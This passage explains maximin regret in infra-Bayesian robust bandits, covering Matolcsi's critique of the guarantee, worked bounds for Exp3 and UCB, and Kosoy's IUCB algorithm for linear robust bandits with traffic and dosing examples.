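Maximin regret is a stricter measure than it first appears, because more than one law in the learner's class can be true of the same environment. If a learner has low regret on every law in the class, the guarantee applies to each true law separately. Appel and Kosoy observe that the learner's average reward will therefore be close to the highest maximin value among the true laws, or above it.

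The two laws at the end of the previous section serve as an example. The loose law allows arm A an expected reward between 0.4 and 0.8, and arm C gives the law its maximin value of 0.45. The tight law allows A only 0.5 to 0.7, and A itself gives the law its maximin value of 0.5. Suppose a learner has regret of at most 200 on each law over 10,000 rounds.

- If nature sometimes holds A at 0.4, only the loose law is true, and the learner expects at least 4,500 − 200 = 4,300.
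- If nature always stays within the tight law, both laws are true, and the learner expects at least 5,000 − 200 = 4,800.

The learner doesn't have to be told which case it is in. Always pulling C would give it zero regret on the loose law but a regret of 500 on the tight one, so a learner with low regret on both has to find out whether A is reliable.

However, the learner is guaranteed only part of what a benign environment offers. If nature keeps A's expected reward at 0.7 throughout, always pulling A would earn 7,000, but the guarantee is still 4,800. Adding a third law under which A's expected reward is exactly 0.7 would raise the guarantee to 6,800, if the learner could keep its regret at 200. But a larger class of laws is never easier to learn and may be much harder. Even the tight law helps only if the learner's regret on it is low enough. If that regret were 700 instead of 200, the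 guarantee would be 4,300, no better than the loose law provides.

### Regret on every law, or on average

A uniform regret bound holds for every law in the class. The alternative is to give the laws prior probabilities and average the regret over them. Suppose a learner has a regret of 50 on a law with prior probability 0.9 and 600 on a law with prior probability 0.1. Its average regret is 105, while the best uniform bound is 600. Someone who knows only the average can still bound the regret on each law by dividing the average by that law's prior probability, which gives 105/0.1 = 1,050 for the less probable law.

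To average over laws, the learner needs a prior on them. Kosoy argues that one can start with a prior that favours simple exact hypotheses and coarsen each hypothesis into a manageable law, which turns the prior on hypotheses into a prior on laws. This addresses the apparent inconsistency of assigning probabilities to laws when the reason for using credal sets was that the learner couldn't assign probabilities to everything.

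Kosoy's other, practical argument is that complicated laws take longer to learn, so a single regret bound for all laws is usually possible only if something limits their complexity. A prior that gives complicated laws less weight allows the learner more regret on them.

As Aryal and colleagues explain, the learner then averages over its uncertainty between laws and assumes the worst case within each law. With probability w on the tight law and 1 − w on the loose one, arm A's value for a single round is 0.5w + 0.4(1 − w), which exceeds C's 0.45 when w is above 1/2. If the learner also assumed the worst case between laws, A would be worth 0.4 however strong the evidence for the tight law, and the learner would never try it. A uniform regret bound doesn't have this effect, because it compares the learner with a different benchmark under each law, and the benchmark under the tight law is 0.5.

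Pathak once suggested covering both options by taking the worst averaged regret across a set of priors over complete environments. This is the uniform measure when the set contains every prior and the averaged measure when it contains only one. Pathak accepted the objection that each hypothesis would again have to describe an environment completely, which is the assumption that laws were meant to remove. Using priors over laws instead avoids this problem, and Kosoy has also proposed that version.

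### How much the guarantee leaves open

David Matolcsi (2023), in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, called the general guarantees proved so far "pretty weak". He argued that a learner with low regret on every law can still behave in plainly foolish ways whenever the environment is more favourable than the worst case the laws allow.

Suppose there are two arms, a and b, and each round has a good or bad outcome that doesn't depend on the arm. Arm a gives a reward of 1 on a good outcome and 0.2 on a bad one. Arm b gives 0.8 and 0 respectively, so it is always worse by 0.2. Each law in the class limits the chance of a bad outcome to some interval, which is the same for both arms. A learner of the kind Matolcsi describes pulls arm b as long as the outcomes alternate between good and bad, starting with good, and switches permanently to arm a when the pattern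 breaks.

With these payoffs, the learner's maximin regret never exceeds 1.6, however long it plays. If the law limits the chance of a bad outcome to 3/4 or less, the pattern soon breaks, and the learner spends at most eight rounds on b on average, losing 0.2 in each. If the law allows a higher chance, the maximin value is below 0.4. Continuing the pattern then requires a good outcome every second round, which gives the learner an average of 0.4 even on b, more than the maximin value.

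But an environment may alternate independently of the learner's choices. The learner then pulls the worse arm in every round and earns 400 in 1,000 rounds, where arm a would have earned 600. The only true law in the class is the one that allows a bad outcome to have any probability. Its benchmark is 200, which the learner easily exceeds.

Classical learners have the same weakness outside their hypothesis class, and Matolcsi grants that laws reduce it. Suppose the outcome is bad in every round whose number is square-free, meaning not divisible by 4, 9 or any other square above 1, and good in the rest. A learner might have the same kind of blind spot for this sequence. Suppose we then add a law under which the outcome is good in every round whose number is divisible by 4 or 9. (A law that counts rounds needs a memory, so it belongs to the wider theory and not to bandits.) This law is true of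 the sequence and guarantees about 0.47 per round on arm a. A learner with the blind spot gets about 0.31, so its regret grows by about 0.15 per round. A low-regret learner therefore can't have this blind spot. The law doesn't have to describe the sequence exactly, as long as it accounts for most of the good outcomes.

It is unclear how many such laws a learner would need. Matolcsi imagines an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns its hand. Then the rain stops and the agent finds a coin in its pocket. No law it knows accounts for this good luck, so its total reward is now well above the benchmark, and the guarantee no longer rules out touching the stove.

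Matolcsi doubts that the problem can be fixed by adding laws that limit how bad everything else can be on average. A law about averages has to specify a period, and an environment with longer and longer runs of good and bad outcomes eventually violates the limit for any fixed period. Limiting the average over the agent's whole life doesn't help either, because laws that refer to the length of the agent's life can be impossible to learn. To test a law under which a stove turns things to gold after burning the agent for half its life, the agent would have to spend half its life getting burned.

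A defender of the theory replied under the post that an agent might touch the stove to explore, as any learner must. Chemists' experiments may also have looked foolish before they led to fertilisers and medicines. Matolcsi answered that the agent in the story had already been burned many times, and that a change in the weather shouldn't remove the guarantee.

The defender then conceded that a regret bound alone doesn't rule out touching the stove, but argued that natural algorithms wouldn't do it. An "upper confidence bound" algorithm picks a hypothesis that fits the observations so far and follows the best policy for it, so it would touch the stove only if some plausible hypothesis made that worthwhile. This is a reasonable defence of those algorithms, but the criticism of the guarantee still stands, because the learner that is misled by alternating outcomes satisfies the same kind of bound.

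The defender also looked for a stricter requirement. Under the law that allows everything, always pulling arm a is optimal, but so is pulling b after a good outcome and a otherwise, because in the worst case no good outcome ever comes. Adding a little random noise makes the second policy worse, since good outcomes then sometimes occur and pulling b after them does 0.2 worse than pulling a. One could therefore require the learner to converge to a policy that is still optimal when a little noise is added to the true law.

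This fails because several laws can be true at once, and in general no single policy is optimal for all of them. The defender considered requiring only that the policy be optimal in this sense for some narrower version of a true law. But that would allow the odd policy again, because there is a narrower law under which pulling b after a good outcome guarantees another. The defender tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough class of hypotheses can never finish learning that the stove is harmful, because there will always be an untested hypothesis under which touching it helps.

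## Why can a learner succeed with finitely many arms?

Take two new arms, A and B, and 10,000 rounds. Under the true law, arm A's expected reward can lie anywhere in [0.3, 0.7] and arm B's is exactly 0.5, so the maximin value is 0.5. Explore-then-commit, a simple strategy for stochastic bandits, tries each arm a fixed number of times and pulls the one with the higher average from then on. If the learner tries each arm 100 times, nature can hold A at 0.7 during the trials, and the learner will almost certainly commit to A. Nature can then hold A at 0.3, so the learner loses 0.2 in each of the remaining 9,800 rounds, or 1,960 in total. Subtracting the 20 it gained on A during the trials leaves a regret of 1,940.

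Longer trials don't solve the problem. If they take up only a small part of the game, the regret still grows in proportion to T, and if they take up a large part, the learner plays the worse arm for too many rounds.

The learner's mistake is to stop updating its averages. After 100 rounds at 0.7 and another 100 at 0.3, A's average falls to 0.5, so a learner that kept updating could leave A with no net loss. But always pulling the arm with the higher average isn't safe either. If B happens to give no reward on its first trial, its average is 0, and the learner stays on A at 0.3 for the rest of the game. The learner also has to occasionally retry arms with low averages.

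*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* proves that these two measures are enough. The learner pulls the arm with the best average so far and occasionally tries the others, at a rate that falls towards zero but never reaches it. Because the learner keeps trying the arm with the best worst case, that arm's average is eventually at least V_h, or very close to it. The arm the learner favours has an average at least as high, so the learner's regret per round shrinks to zero. The proof doesn't show how quickly this happens, but two standard bandit algorithms have explicit bounds.

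### Nature as an ordinary adversary

Kosoy remarks that adversarial bandit algorithms can handle finitely many arms, and focuses on other cases.

Nature moves after the learner, but this gives it no more power than the owner of the rigged casino has. Its response depends only on the history and the arm, so the response that each of the k arms would get is already determined before the learner picks. Let g_t(x) be the expected reward of arm x under that response in round t. The response belongs to the credal set h(x), so g_t(x) is at least v_h(x), whatever has happened so far.

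Such a list is a legal move in an adversarial bandit. Under the usual rules, as *Fast EXP3 Algorithms* (2025) states them, the adversary knows the learner's algorithm and the history, and only has to fix every arm's reward before it sees which arm the learner's random draw selects. For this game, Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove that an algorithm called Exp3 satisfies, for every arm x,

E[g_1(x) + … + g_T(x)] − E[g_1(x_1) + … + g_T(x_T)] ≤ √(2 T k ln k)

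Let x be the arm with the best worst case. Its g_t(x) is at least V_h in every round, so the first expectation is at least T × V_h. The second expectation is the learner's expected total reward. The maximin regret is therefore at most √(2 T k ln k), or about 167 for two arms and 10,000 rounds.

Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi point out that the left-hand side has no natural interpretation as regret when nature reacts to the learner. This doesn't matter here because the left-hand side is only a step towards the comparison with T × V_h, and g_t(x) ≥ v_h(x) holds on every history.

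### How Exp3 works

Exp3 is short for "exponential weights for exploration and exploitation". It estimates each arm's total loss, where the loss in a round is 1 minus the reward, and repeats four steps:

1. Draw an arm at random from the current probabilities p_t(x), which are equal at the start.
2. Observe the reward and work out the loss.
3. Divide the loss by the pulled arm's probability, and add the result to that arm's estimated total L(x). Leave the other totals as they are.
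4. Make each arm's next probability proportional to exp(−η L(x)), where η is a small positive number.

The division in step 3 makes up for the rounds in which the learner doesn't see an arm's loss. If the learner chooses an arm with probability 0.2 and the arm's loss is 0.6, its estimate for the round is 3 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.6. Slivkins calls these estimates "fake costs". They let the learner use Hedge, a weighting method for games in which the player sees every arm's loss in every round.

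The number η determines how strongly the learner reacts to each result. For two arms and 10,000 rounds, the bound above uses η = √(2 ln k / (T k)), or about 0.0083, so a single result hardly matters. Suppose the learner pulls A in the first round and gets 0.3. The loss is 0.7, the estimated loss is 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, and A's probability falls from 0.5 to about 0.497. But if A's reward is 0.3 and B's is 0.5 in every round, the gap between their total estimated losses grows by 0.2 per round on average. After 2,500 rounds the gap is about 500, and A's probability is down to about 1.5%.

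Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's proof shows why this value of η is a good choice. For any fixed η, the left-hand side of the inequality is at most

(ln k)/η + η k T/2

A small η makes the first term large, because the learner is slow to abandon poor arms. A large η makes the second term large, because the learner overreacts to noise in its estimates, which are occasionally huge for arms it is unlikely to choose. The chosen η makes the two terms equal, and their sum is √(2 T k ln k). A learner that doesn't know T can shrink η over time, which raises the bound to 2√(T k ln k), or about 235 in the example.

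These bounds apply only to the expected total. Because its estimates are noisy, Exp3 can do much worse in an unlucky run. The variant Exp3.P adds a small bonus to every estimate and never lets an arm's probability fall below a set minimum. With probability at least 1 − δ, its hindsight regret is at most 5.15√(T k ln(k/δ)), which is about 1,400 for two arms, 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.05.

### An optimistic rule

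The second algorithm follows a principle called optimism in the face of uncertainty instead of drawing arms at random. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe it as collecting the environments that are still plausible given the data, picking the most favourable one, and doing whatever is best in it. In a robust bandit, the learner is optimistic about which law is true, but still assumes the worst outcome distribution that each law allows.

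An upper-confidence rule, or UCB, does this with one number per arm. The learner pulls every arm once, and from then on always pulls the arm with the highest index:

index(x) = average reward from x so far + √(ln T / n)

Here n is the number of times the learner has pulled x, and the second term is a bonus for arms the learner has pulled only a few times. The standard analysis is for stochastic bandits, but if all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the rule also has low maximin regret when nature changes the distributions. The proof has three steps.

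**The worst-case best arm's index almost never falls below V_h.** Whenever the learner pulls this arm, nature has to give it an expected reward of at least V_h. Nature can use the history to choose the expectation, but it can't control how far the actual reward deviates from it. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality limits the sum of such deviations. For n rewards between 0 and 1, it gives

P(total reward ≤ sum of the expectations − s) ≤ exp(−2s²/n)

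where each expectation is conditional on everything that happened before that reward. Hoeffding's inequality gives the same bound for independent rewards. With s = √(n ln T), the right-hand side is 1/T². A shortfall of s in the total is a shortfall of √(ln T / n) in the average, which is exactly the bonus. So after any particular number of pulls, the index is below V_h with probability at most 1/T². There are at most T such numbers to consider, so the probability that the index ever falls below V_h is at most 1/T.

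**Every arm that the learner still pulls has given an average reward of nearly V_h.** Suppose the worst-case best arm's index stays at or above V_h. When the learner pulls some arm x for the last time, after n earlier pulls, it chooses x because x has the highest index. That index is therefore at least V_h, so the average of the n earlier rewards is at least V_h − √(ln T / n). Their total is at most √(n ln T) below n × V_h, and the last pull adds at most 1 to this shortfall.

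**The shortfalls of all the arms have a small sum.** Write n_x for the number of pulls of arm x before its last. These numbers add up to less than T, and the sum of their square roots is largest when they are all equal, so the shortfalls add up to at most k + √(k T ln T). The unlucky case, in which the index does fall below V_h, has a probability of at most 1/T and costs at most T, so it adds at most 1 to the expected regret. Altogether,

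R_T ≤ k + 1 + √(k T ln T)

For two arms and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 432. Exp3's bound of 167 is lower, but the UCB proof also applies to single runs, because its second step uses the rewards the learner actually received. With probability at least 1 − 1/T, the learner's total reward in a single run is no more than about 431 below T × V_h.

The proof uses probability only for the worst-case best arm, so it doesn't matter what nature does with the others. For arms A and B, suppose for simplicity that every reward equals its expectation. If nature holds A at 0.7 for the first 100 pulls and at 0.3 from then on, the rule pulls A about 450 times in 10,000 rounds. Its regret is about 50, compared with 1,940 for explore-then-commit. Nature can cause slightly more regret by holding A at 0.46 throughout. The learner then pulls A about 1,700 times and loses 0.04 each time, for a regret of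 about 69, the most possible in this simplified case. Regret stays small because A's average soon drops if its rewards are much lower than B's, and each pull loses little if they are only slightly lower.

### What the adversary costs

Letting nature vary the distributions adds little to the worst-case regret. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi show that, even in stochastic bandits, every learner has regret of at least √(k T)/20 on some problem. In these hard problems, every arm pays 1 with probability 1/2 except one, whose probability is higher by about √(k/T). The learner can't try all the arms often enough to detect such a small difference reliably. The same lower bound applies to robust bandits, because they include these problems, and the UCB bound exceeds it only by a constant and a logarithmic factor.

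The rule does lose a second guarantee. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that when an arm's fixed mean is clearly below the best one, a UCB learner soon stops pulling it, so the regret depends on the gaps between the arms' means and can be much smaller than √T. In a robust bandit, nature can choose the gap. The 0.04 in the example is the most damaging gap for 10,000 rounds, and nature would choose a smaller one in a longer game.

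A learner that sees more than its reward can sometimes recover this guarantee. *Adversarial Learning in Games with Bandit Feedback* (2026) studies games in which the opponent has a finite list of moves and the learner sees which one the opponent played. The Maximin-UCB algorithm keeps a separate average payoff for each combination of the two players' moves. Each combination has a fixed mean payoff, so the opponent can't change the gap between that payoff and the maximin value. A combination whose payoff is Δ below the maximin value adds at most about 2 + (6 ln T)/Δ to the regret.

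### Why predictability is safe here

UCB is deterministic, so anyone who has seen the rewards so far can work out which arm it will pull next. This is a serious weakness if the benchmark is hindsight regret. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe an adversary that gives the arm the learner is about to pull a reward of 0 and another arm a reward of 1. With two arms, the learner earns 0 over T rounds, while the two arms' rewards add up to T. At least one arm therefore has a total of T/2 or more, so the learner's hindsight regret is at least T/2. Exp3 avoids this by choosing arms at random, so the adversary can't predict which one it will pull.

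In a robust bandit, nature can keep the learner's reward at 0 in every round only if the law allows an expected reward of 0 for every arm the learner pulls. UCB pulls every arm at least once, so nature can do this to UCB only if every arm's guaranteed value is 0. The maximin value is then 0, and so is the regret.

UCB can fail against a stronger benchmark even in a less hostile environment. *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (2025) constructs problems in which the arms' means change partway through the game. UCB's old averages then keep it from returning to an arm that has become better, and its regret grows in proportion to T. But an arm's guaranteed value is no higher than its mean before the change, so the later improvement of an arm that started out worse doesn't raise the maximin value.

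Some kinds of randomness are harmful. Thompson sampling is a popular Bayesian method. In each round, it draws a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and does whatever is best under that hypothesis. *Matrix games with bandit feedback* (O'Donoghue, Lattimore and Osband, 2020) gives a game in which this fails. The learner's first option gives a reward of r or 0, depending on the opponent's move, and the second gives 0 or −1. The learner considers r = 1 and r = −1 equally likely, but the true value is 1, so the first option guarantees at least 0.

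The opponent always makes the move under which the two options give rewards of 0 and −1, so the learner never finds out what r is. In half of the rounds the learner draws r = −1, and its best plan is then to toss a fair coin between the options. It therefore takes the second option in a quarter of all rounds and loses 1 each time, so its regret over T rounds is about T/4.

An optimistic learner would have assumed r = 1 until the data ruled it out. O'Donoghue and colleagues prove that a UCB rule for such games has regret of at most 1 + 2√(m k T ln(2 m k T²)) against any opponent, where m is the number of moves the opponent has. They conclude that deterministic optimism is crucial. When Thompson sampling draws a pessimistic hypothesis, the opponent can exploit it without revealing anything.

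### No list of laws

Neither Exp3 nor UCB uses the class H. Each needs only the number of arms, the rewards and, in the simplest versions, the number of rounds. Their bounds therefore hold for every law that is true of the environment, including laws outside H. In the previous section's example where nature keeps arm A's expected reward at 0.7, the learner needed an extra law in its class to be sure of getting close to 7,000. With just arms A and C, UCB's expected total is at least 7,000 − 432 = 6,568 without being given that law.

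The learner also doesn't need to identify the credal sets, and usually couldn't. If nature holds an arm at 0.46 for the whole game, the data can't show whether the arm could have dropped to 0.3. An arm's observed average is unlikely to fall below its guaranteed value by more than the bonus, so the data give an upper limit on that value but no lower limit.

Optimism suits this one-sided evidence. A UCB index is roughly the highest guaranteed value that the arm's record still allows, and the learner acts as if the arm had that value. If the rewards are good enough, it doesn't matter that the true guaranteed value is lower. If they aren't, the arm's average falls until another arm has a higher index. An arm can't keep yielding less than V_h without lowering its average, so the learner doesn't need to know in advance which arms are unreliable.

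### The cost of many arms

Both algorithms learn about each arm separately, so their bounds grow with the number of arms. For 10,000 rounds they are:

| Number of arms | Exp3 bound | UCB bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 167 | 432 |
| 10 | 679 | 971 |
| 100 | 3,035 | 3,136 |
| 1,000 | 11,754 | 10,598 |

With rewards between 0 and 1, the regret over 10,000 rounds can't exceed 10,000, so the bounds for 1,000 arms are useless because they are larger than that. More rounds would make the bounds useful for any particular number of arms, but the number of rounds has to grow faster than the number of arms, and no number of rounds is enough for infinitely many arms.

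A cleverer algorithm can't solve the problem without further assumptions. Suppose one of a million arms always gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 0. If the learner has no information about which arm is the good one, 10,000 pulls give it at most a 1% chance of finding it, so its expected regret is at least 9,900. Kosoy and Pathak make a similar point about learners that compete with the best strategy in a finite class while assuming nothing about the environment. Such a learner's regret grows with the square root of the size of the class, so they call the situation "hopeless" when the class is large.

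Even the toy traffic problem has too many arms to try one by one. The city sets four durations, a green and a red phase at each of two crossings. If each duration can be any whole number of seconds from 10 to 60, there are 51⁴, or about 6.8 million, settings. At one setting a day, UCB would need about 18,500 years to try each once. But the toy law has only two unknown constants, and a single day's traffic counts are evidence about both, whichever setting the city used. Exp3 and UCB do not use those counts because they use only the reward from each outcome.

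## How can a learner succeed with infinitely many arms?

With infinitely many arms, a learner has to use what it sees on one arm to judge others it has never tried. The toy traffic law makes this easy, because its two unknown constants are the same for every light setting. They are θ₁, the expected total number of residents' trips, and θ₂, the expected traffic on the through road. The city can estimate both by averaging its daily counts. After 100 days the standard error is at most 0.1 for θ₁ and 0.05 for θ₂. From these estimates the city can calculate the guaranteed value of every light setting, including the millions it hasn't tried.

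### The best lights under a known law

The earlier traffic calculation fixed both cycles at 60 seconds. In Kosoy's version, the city also chooses the length of each cycle, because it can give each of the four phases any duration between a minimum and a maximum.

If the residents' red phase at a crossing lasts u and their green phase lasts w, a resident's expected wait is u²/(2(u + w)) and a through driver's is w²/(2(u + w)).

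Let θ₁ be 0.9 and θ₂ be 0.1, and let the shortest permitted phase be 1. As with the 60-second cycles, the best lights are the same at both crossings. The guaranteed value is then

−(0.45u² + 0.1w²)/(u + w)

Shortening both phases in proportion shortens every wait, so at least one phase should be at its minimum. Here that is the residents' red phase, because there are many more residents than through drivers. With u = 1, the best green phase is w = √5.5 − 1, or about 1.35, and the guaranteed value is about −0.269. Setting both phases to 1 would guarantee −0.275.

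Small errors in the estimates do little harm. If the city believed the constants were 0.8 and 0.2, it would set every phase to 1 and lose only 0.006 per day in guaranteed value.

The actual reward can still jump between neighbouring arms. Suppose the residents' green phase is 1.35 at both crossings and their red phase at the cinema crossing is 2. They all go to the beach if the red phase on the beach road is below 1.2, and otherwise they all go to the cinema. Lengthening the beach road's red phase from just under 1.2 to just over it lowers the expected reward from −0.32 to −0.60. The guaranteed value is about −0.60 on both sides of the threshold, because it allows for everybody going to the cinema.

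The theory of adversarial linear bandits rules out abrupt changes in the outcome distribution as the arm varies. Kosoy allows them as long as the distribution stays within the set of possible ones, and requires regularity only in how that set depends on the arm.

### Four assumptions

Kosoy's guarantee is for linear robust bandits, which satisfy four assumptions about the laws and the reward.

A law can restrict only the mean outcome, by requiring it to lie in a closed, convex set K_h(x). So if the learner plays one arm many times, the average outcome will almost certainly be close to K_h(x), even if nature changes the distribution in every round.

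This assumption is less restrictive than it looks. With finitely many outcomes, one can code each outcome as a list with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so that the mean outcome is the full list of probabilities. If a law has to restrict how much a reward t varies, one can include t² in the outcome, so that the mean outcome contains the averages of both t and t².

The restrictions must also be linear equations, and K_h(x) contains every point of the outcome space that solves them. A law can therefore fix an event's probability at 0.2 but can't merely require it to be at least 0.2. In the earlier three-arm example, A and C fit this assumption, but B doesn't, because the law gives only a range for the probability of its best outcome. Kosoy adopted the assumption because it makes a regret bound much easier to derive, and reports that simple examples with inequalities often have poor bounds.

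Outcomes have to contain more than the reward because equations are needed. If the learner sees only a reward between 0 and 1, a linear equation can fix the mean reward at a single value or leave it completely free, but can't confine it to an interval such as [0.3, 0.7].

A richer outcome makes such an interval possible. For example, an arm might have a lamp that turns green with probability 0.3, turns red with probability 0.3, and otherwise stays dark. The arm always pays 1 on green and 0 on red, and nature decides what it pays when the lamp is dark. The law consists of two equations, one for each colour, and together they confine the expected reward to [0.3, 0.7]. The learner can also discover the lower limit. If nature holds the expected reward at 0.7 for the whole game, the rewards alone don't reveal this limit, but the learner sees green in only about 30% of rounds and can infer that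 the expected reward could fall to about 0.3.

The third assumption concerns the reward, which must be convex in the outcome and must not change faster than the outcome does:

|r(x,y) − r(x,y′)| ≤ ‖y − y′‖

The distance on the right depends on the shape of the outcome space. When mean outcomes are lists of probabilities, the distance between two of them is the sum of the absolute differences between their entries. Convexity ensures that the average reward over several rounds of playing one arm is at least r(x,ȳ), where ȳ is the average outcome. The inequality then ensures that, if ȳ is within ε of K_h(x), the average reward is at least v_h(x) − ε. Neither condition limits how the reward depends on the arm.

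Traffic jams would violate convexity. Suppose the total delay on a road is the square of its traffic, y, and the reward is −y². Steady traffic of 1/2 gives a reward of −1/4, but a road that is empty half the time and full the other half averages −1/2.

Kosoy deals with such cases by replacing the reward at each mean outcome with the lowest expected reward among distributions with that mean, which here is −y. This leaves the guaranteed values unchanged, because nature could already choose the worst distribution. Any regret bound for the new reward also holds for the original one. But the new reward may change faster than the old one, which weakens the bound, and in some cases there is no limit on how fast it changes.

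Finally, a law must have a finite list of unknown parameters θ, and its equations F(x,θ,y) = 0 must be bilinear. This means that they are linear in the mean outcome y for fixed parameters, and linear in the parameters for a fixed y. They may depend on the arm in any continuous way. The traffic law's equations are

y_beach + y_cinema − θ₁ = 0

y_through − θ₂ = 0

Adding a coordinate that always equals 1 to both the parameters and the outcome makes every term a product of a parameter and an outcome coordinate. The parameter space then has three dimensions.

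The equations determine which mean outcomes are possible under a given law, and so what each arm guarantees. Because they are bilinear, they become linear equations for the unknown parameters once an average outcome is given. Each average the learner observes therefore rules out all laws except those close to a flat slice of the parameter space.

### A patient whose symptoms depend on the doses

In the traffic example, every arm is equally informative. Kosoy's patient example is harder because the possible outcomes depend on the doses. We can call the three symptoms fever, pain and rash, where the law leaves pain unrestricted. The probability of fever is f(x) + θg(x), where x is the list of doses and θ is the patient's unknown constant. The probability of a rash has a separate formula of this kind, with its own constant, for each of the four combinations of fever and pain.

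Conditional probabilities may not look like linear equations, but they become linear when multiplied out. If q is the probability of a rash given fever without pain, the equation is

P(fever and rash, no pain) − q × P(fever, no pain) = 0

The symptoms can combine in eight ways, so the mean outcome is a list of eight probabilities that add up to 1. The law has five equations, one for each unknown constant. They leave nature two free choices each month: the probability of pain with a fever and the probability of pain without one.

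The worst choice isn't always to cause as much pain as possible. Suppose a fever costs 0.2, pain costs 0.1 and a rash costs 0.7, and that some list of doses leads to these probabilities:

| | Probability | Chance of rash without pain | Chance of rash with pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| No fever | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

If the patient has a fever, the expected further loss is 0.21 without pain and 0.17 with it. Without a fever, it is 0.035 without pain and 0.24 with it. So in the worst case, the patient has pain exactly when there is no fever. The guaranteed value of these doses is −(0.2 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.21 + 0.6 × 0.24), or about −0.31.

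The doctor may also learn nothing about a constant from some doses. For example, if g(x) is zero, the frequency of fever doesn't depend on θ. The learner therefore needs a rule for choosing arms that keeps its reward high while it learns the constants that matter.

### The IUCB algorithm

Kosoy's algorithm is called IUCB, for "imprecise upper confidence bound". It follows the same optimistic principle as UCB, but instead of a record for each arm it keeps a confidence set, which contains all the laws that it has not yet ruled out. It starts with the whole class H and works in cycles:

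1. Find the law in the confidence set with the highest maximin value, and take its worst-case best arm.
2. Play this arm repeatedly, and after each round update ȳ, the average outcome since the cycle began.
3. End the cycle when ȳ is clearly inconsistent with at least one law in the confidence set.
4. Remove every law that is too inconsistent with ȳ for chance to explain, and start a new cycle.

To measure inconsistency, IUCB calculates how far a law's parameters θ are from the nearest parameters whose equations ȳ satisfies exactly. Call this distance d(θ). If a cycle has lasted τ rounds, it ends when

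√τ × (largest d(θ) in the confidence set) ≥ 2(D_Z + 1)η

D_Z is the dimension of the parameter space. At the end of the cycle, the learner keeps only the laws with d(θ) ≤ η/√τ, where η sets how much the learner allows for chance.

A game in Kosoy's 2024 thesis shows how this works. The learner turns a dial to any angle x and then sees outcome 0, 1 or 2. The reward is 1 for outcome 2 and 0 otherwise. The distributions over the three outcomes form a triangle, with the uniform distribution at its centre. Nature can choose any distribution on the line through the centre at angle x + θ, where θ is unknown.

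The best dial setting makes the line parallel to the side of the triangle between outcomes 0 and 1. Outcome 2 then has probability 1/3 everywhere on the line, so the maximin value is 1/3. Nature can lower the probability of outcome 2 to about 0.26 if the dial is 10 degrees off, and to 0 if it is 30 degrees off.

The maximin value is the same for every θ, so IUCB may pick any law at first. Suppose its choice leaves the dial 10 degrees off. If nature picks the uniform distribution in every round, ȳ stays near the centre of the triangle. Every law's line passes through that centre, so the learner never discovers the error. It still gets an expected reward of 1/3 per round, so it has no regret.

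If nature instead does as much damage as it can, outcomes 0, 1 and 2 have probabilities of about 0.74, 0 and 0.26. The average outcome moves towards this point, which is off the line the learner expected. Only one line passes through both this point and the centre, so the learner can work out the true angle and correct the dial.

In this game, the loss per round is proportional to the distance between the mean outcome and the expected line. Nature can therefore reduce the reward only by moving the average outcome away from that line, which reveals the error. Over τ rounds, random variation can hide a displacement of about 1/√τ, but the resulting total loss is only about τ × 1/√τ = √τ.

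A cycle has no fixed length, and the last one may run until the game ends. But unlike the explore-then-commit learner, IUCB keeps checking the arm it has chosen, so nature gains little by offering good outcomes early in a cycle and poor ones later.

### Why the regret stays low

The proof first shows that the learner is unlikely to remove the true law. After τ rounds on one arm, the average outcome is almost certainly within about D_W^(5/6)/√τ of the solutions to the true law's equations, where D_W is the number of independent equations. An error of this size in the outcome can become up to R times larger when the learner converts it into a distance between parameters. Kosoy therefore sets η to a constant times

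R × D_W^(5/6) × √ln(C D_W T)

where C is the difference between the highest and lowest possible rewards.

As long as the true law remains in the confidence set, the most optimistic law's maximin value is at least V_h. By the third assumption, the learner's average reward in a cycle can fall short of that value by no more than the distance between ȳ and the mean outcomes that the optimistic law allows. If this distance is large, the optimistic law is inconsistent with ȳ and the cycle soon ends. The stopping rule limits the regret of a cycle of τ rounds to about

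8(1/S + 1)(D_Z + 1)η√τ + C

The sine S measures how sharply the solutions to a law's equations cut the boundary of the outcome space. The final C allows for one bad round before the learner notices it should stop.

Kosoy then uses the volume of the confidence set to limit the number of cycles. Every cut makes the set much narrower in at least one direction. The cut has to be deep to remove much volume, because in many dimensions most of a shape's volume can lie near its middle. For example, in a ten-dimensional double cone, which narrows to a point at both ends, removing everything more than halfway from the middle to either point takes away less than 0.1% of the volume. Removing everything more than 1/11 of the way takes away about 39%.

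Kosoy proves that if any convex shape in D dimensions is reduced to 1/(D + 1) of its extent in some direction, it loses at least 1/e², or about 13.5%, of its volume. This explains the factor D_Z + 1 in the stopping rule. The rule has an extra factor of 2 because the proof later disregards some directions.

The volume can't keep shrinking by this much unless the set becomes very thin in some direction. Once its thickness in a direction is less than about 1/√T, the remaining uncertainty there adds little to the regret. The proof then disregards that direction and repeats the argument with the volume in the others. There are only D_Z directions to disregard, so the number of cycles with substantial regret is at most about

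6.9 × D_Z² × ln(D_Z R √T)

The lengths of these cycles add up to no more than T. As in the proof for UCB, the sum of their square roots is largest when they are all equally long. The maximin regret over T rounds is therefore at most

Õ(R S⁻¹ D_Z² D_W^(5/6) √T + D_Z² C)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- **T** is the number of rounds.
- **D_Z** is the dimension of the parameter space.
- **D_W** is the number of independent equations on the mean outcome.
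- **C** is the range of the reward.
- **S** is the sine, and the bound gets worse as it approaches 0.
- **R** is the size of the largest parameter vector in the class, in units that reflect how strongly the equations can magnify errors.
- **Õ** means that the expression leaves out constant factors and logarithms.

Neither the number of arms nor the number of adjustable settings per arm appears in the bound. IUCB plays only arms that have the best worst case under some law, and it needs only one such arm for each law. If a law has only a few parameters, these arms form a family with only a few dimensions, however many arms there are.

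Kosoy also proves a similar bound on δ-regret, which covers unlucky runs. Neither result bounds the computing time IUCB needs to find the most optimistic law or measure its distances.

### How many rounds the bound requires

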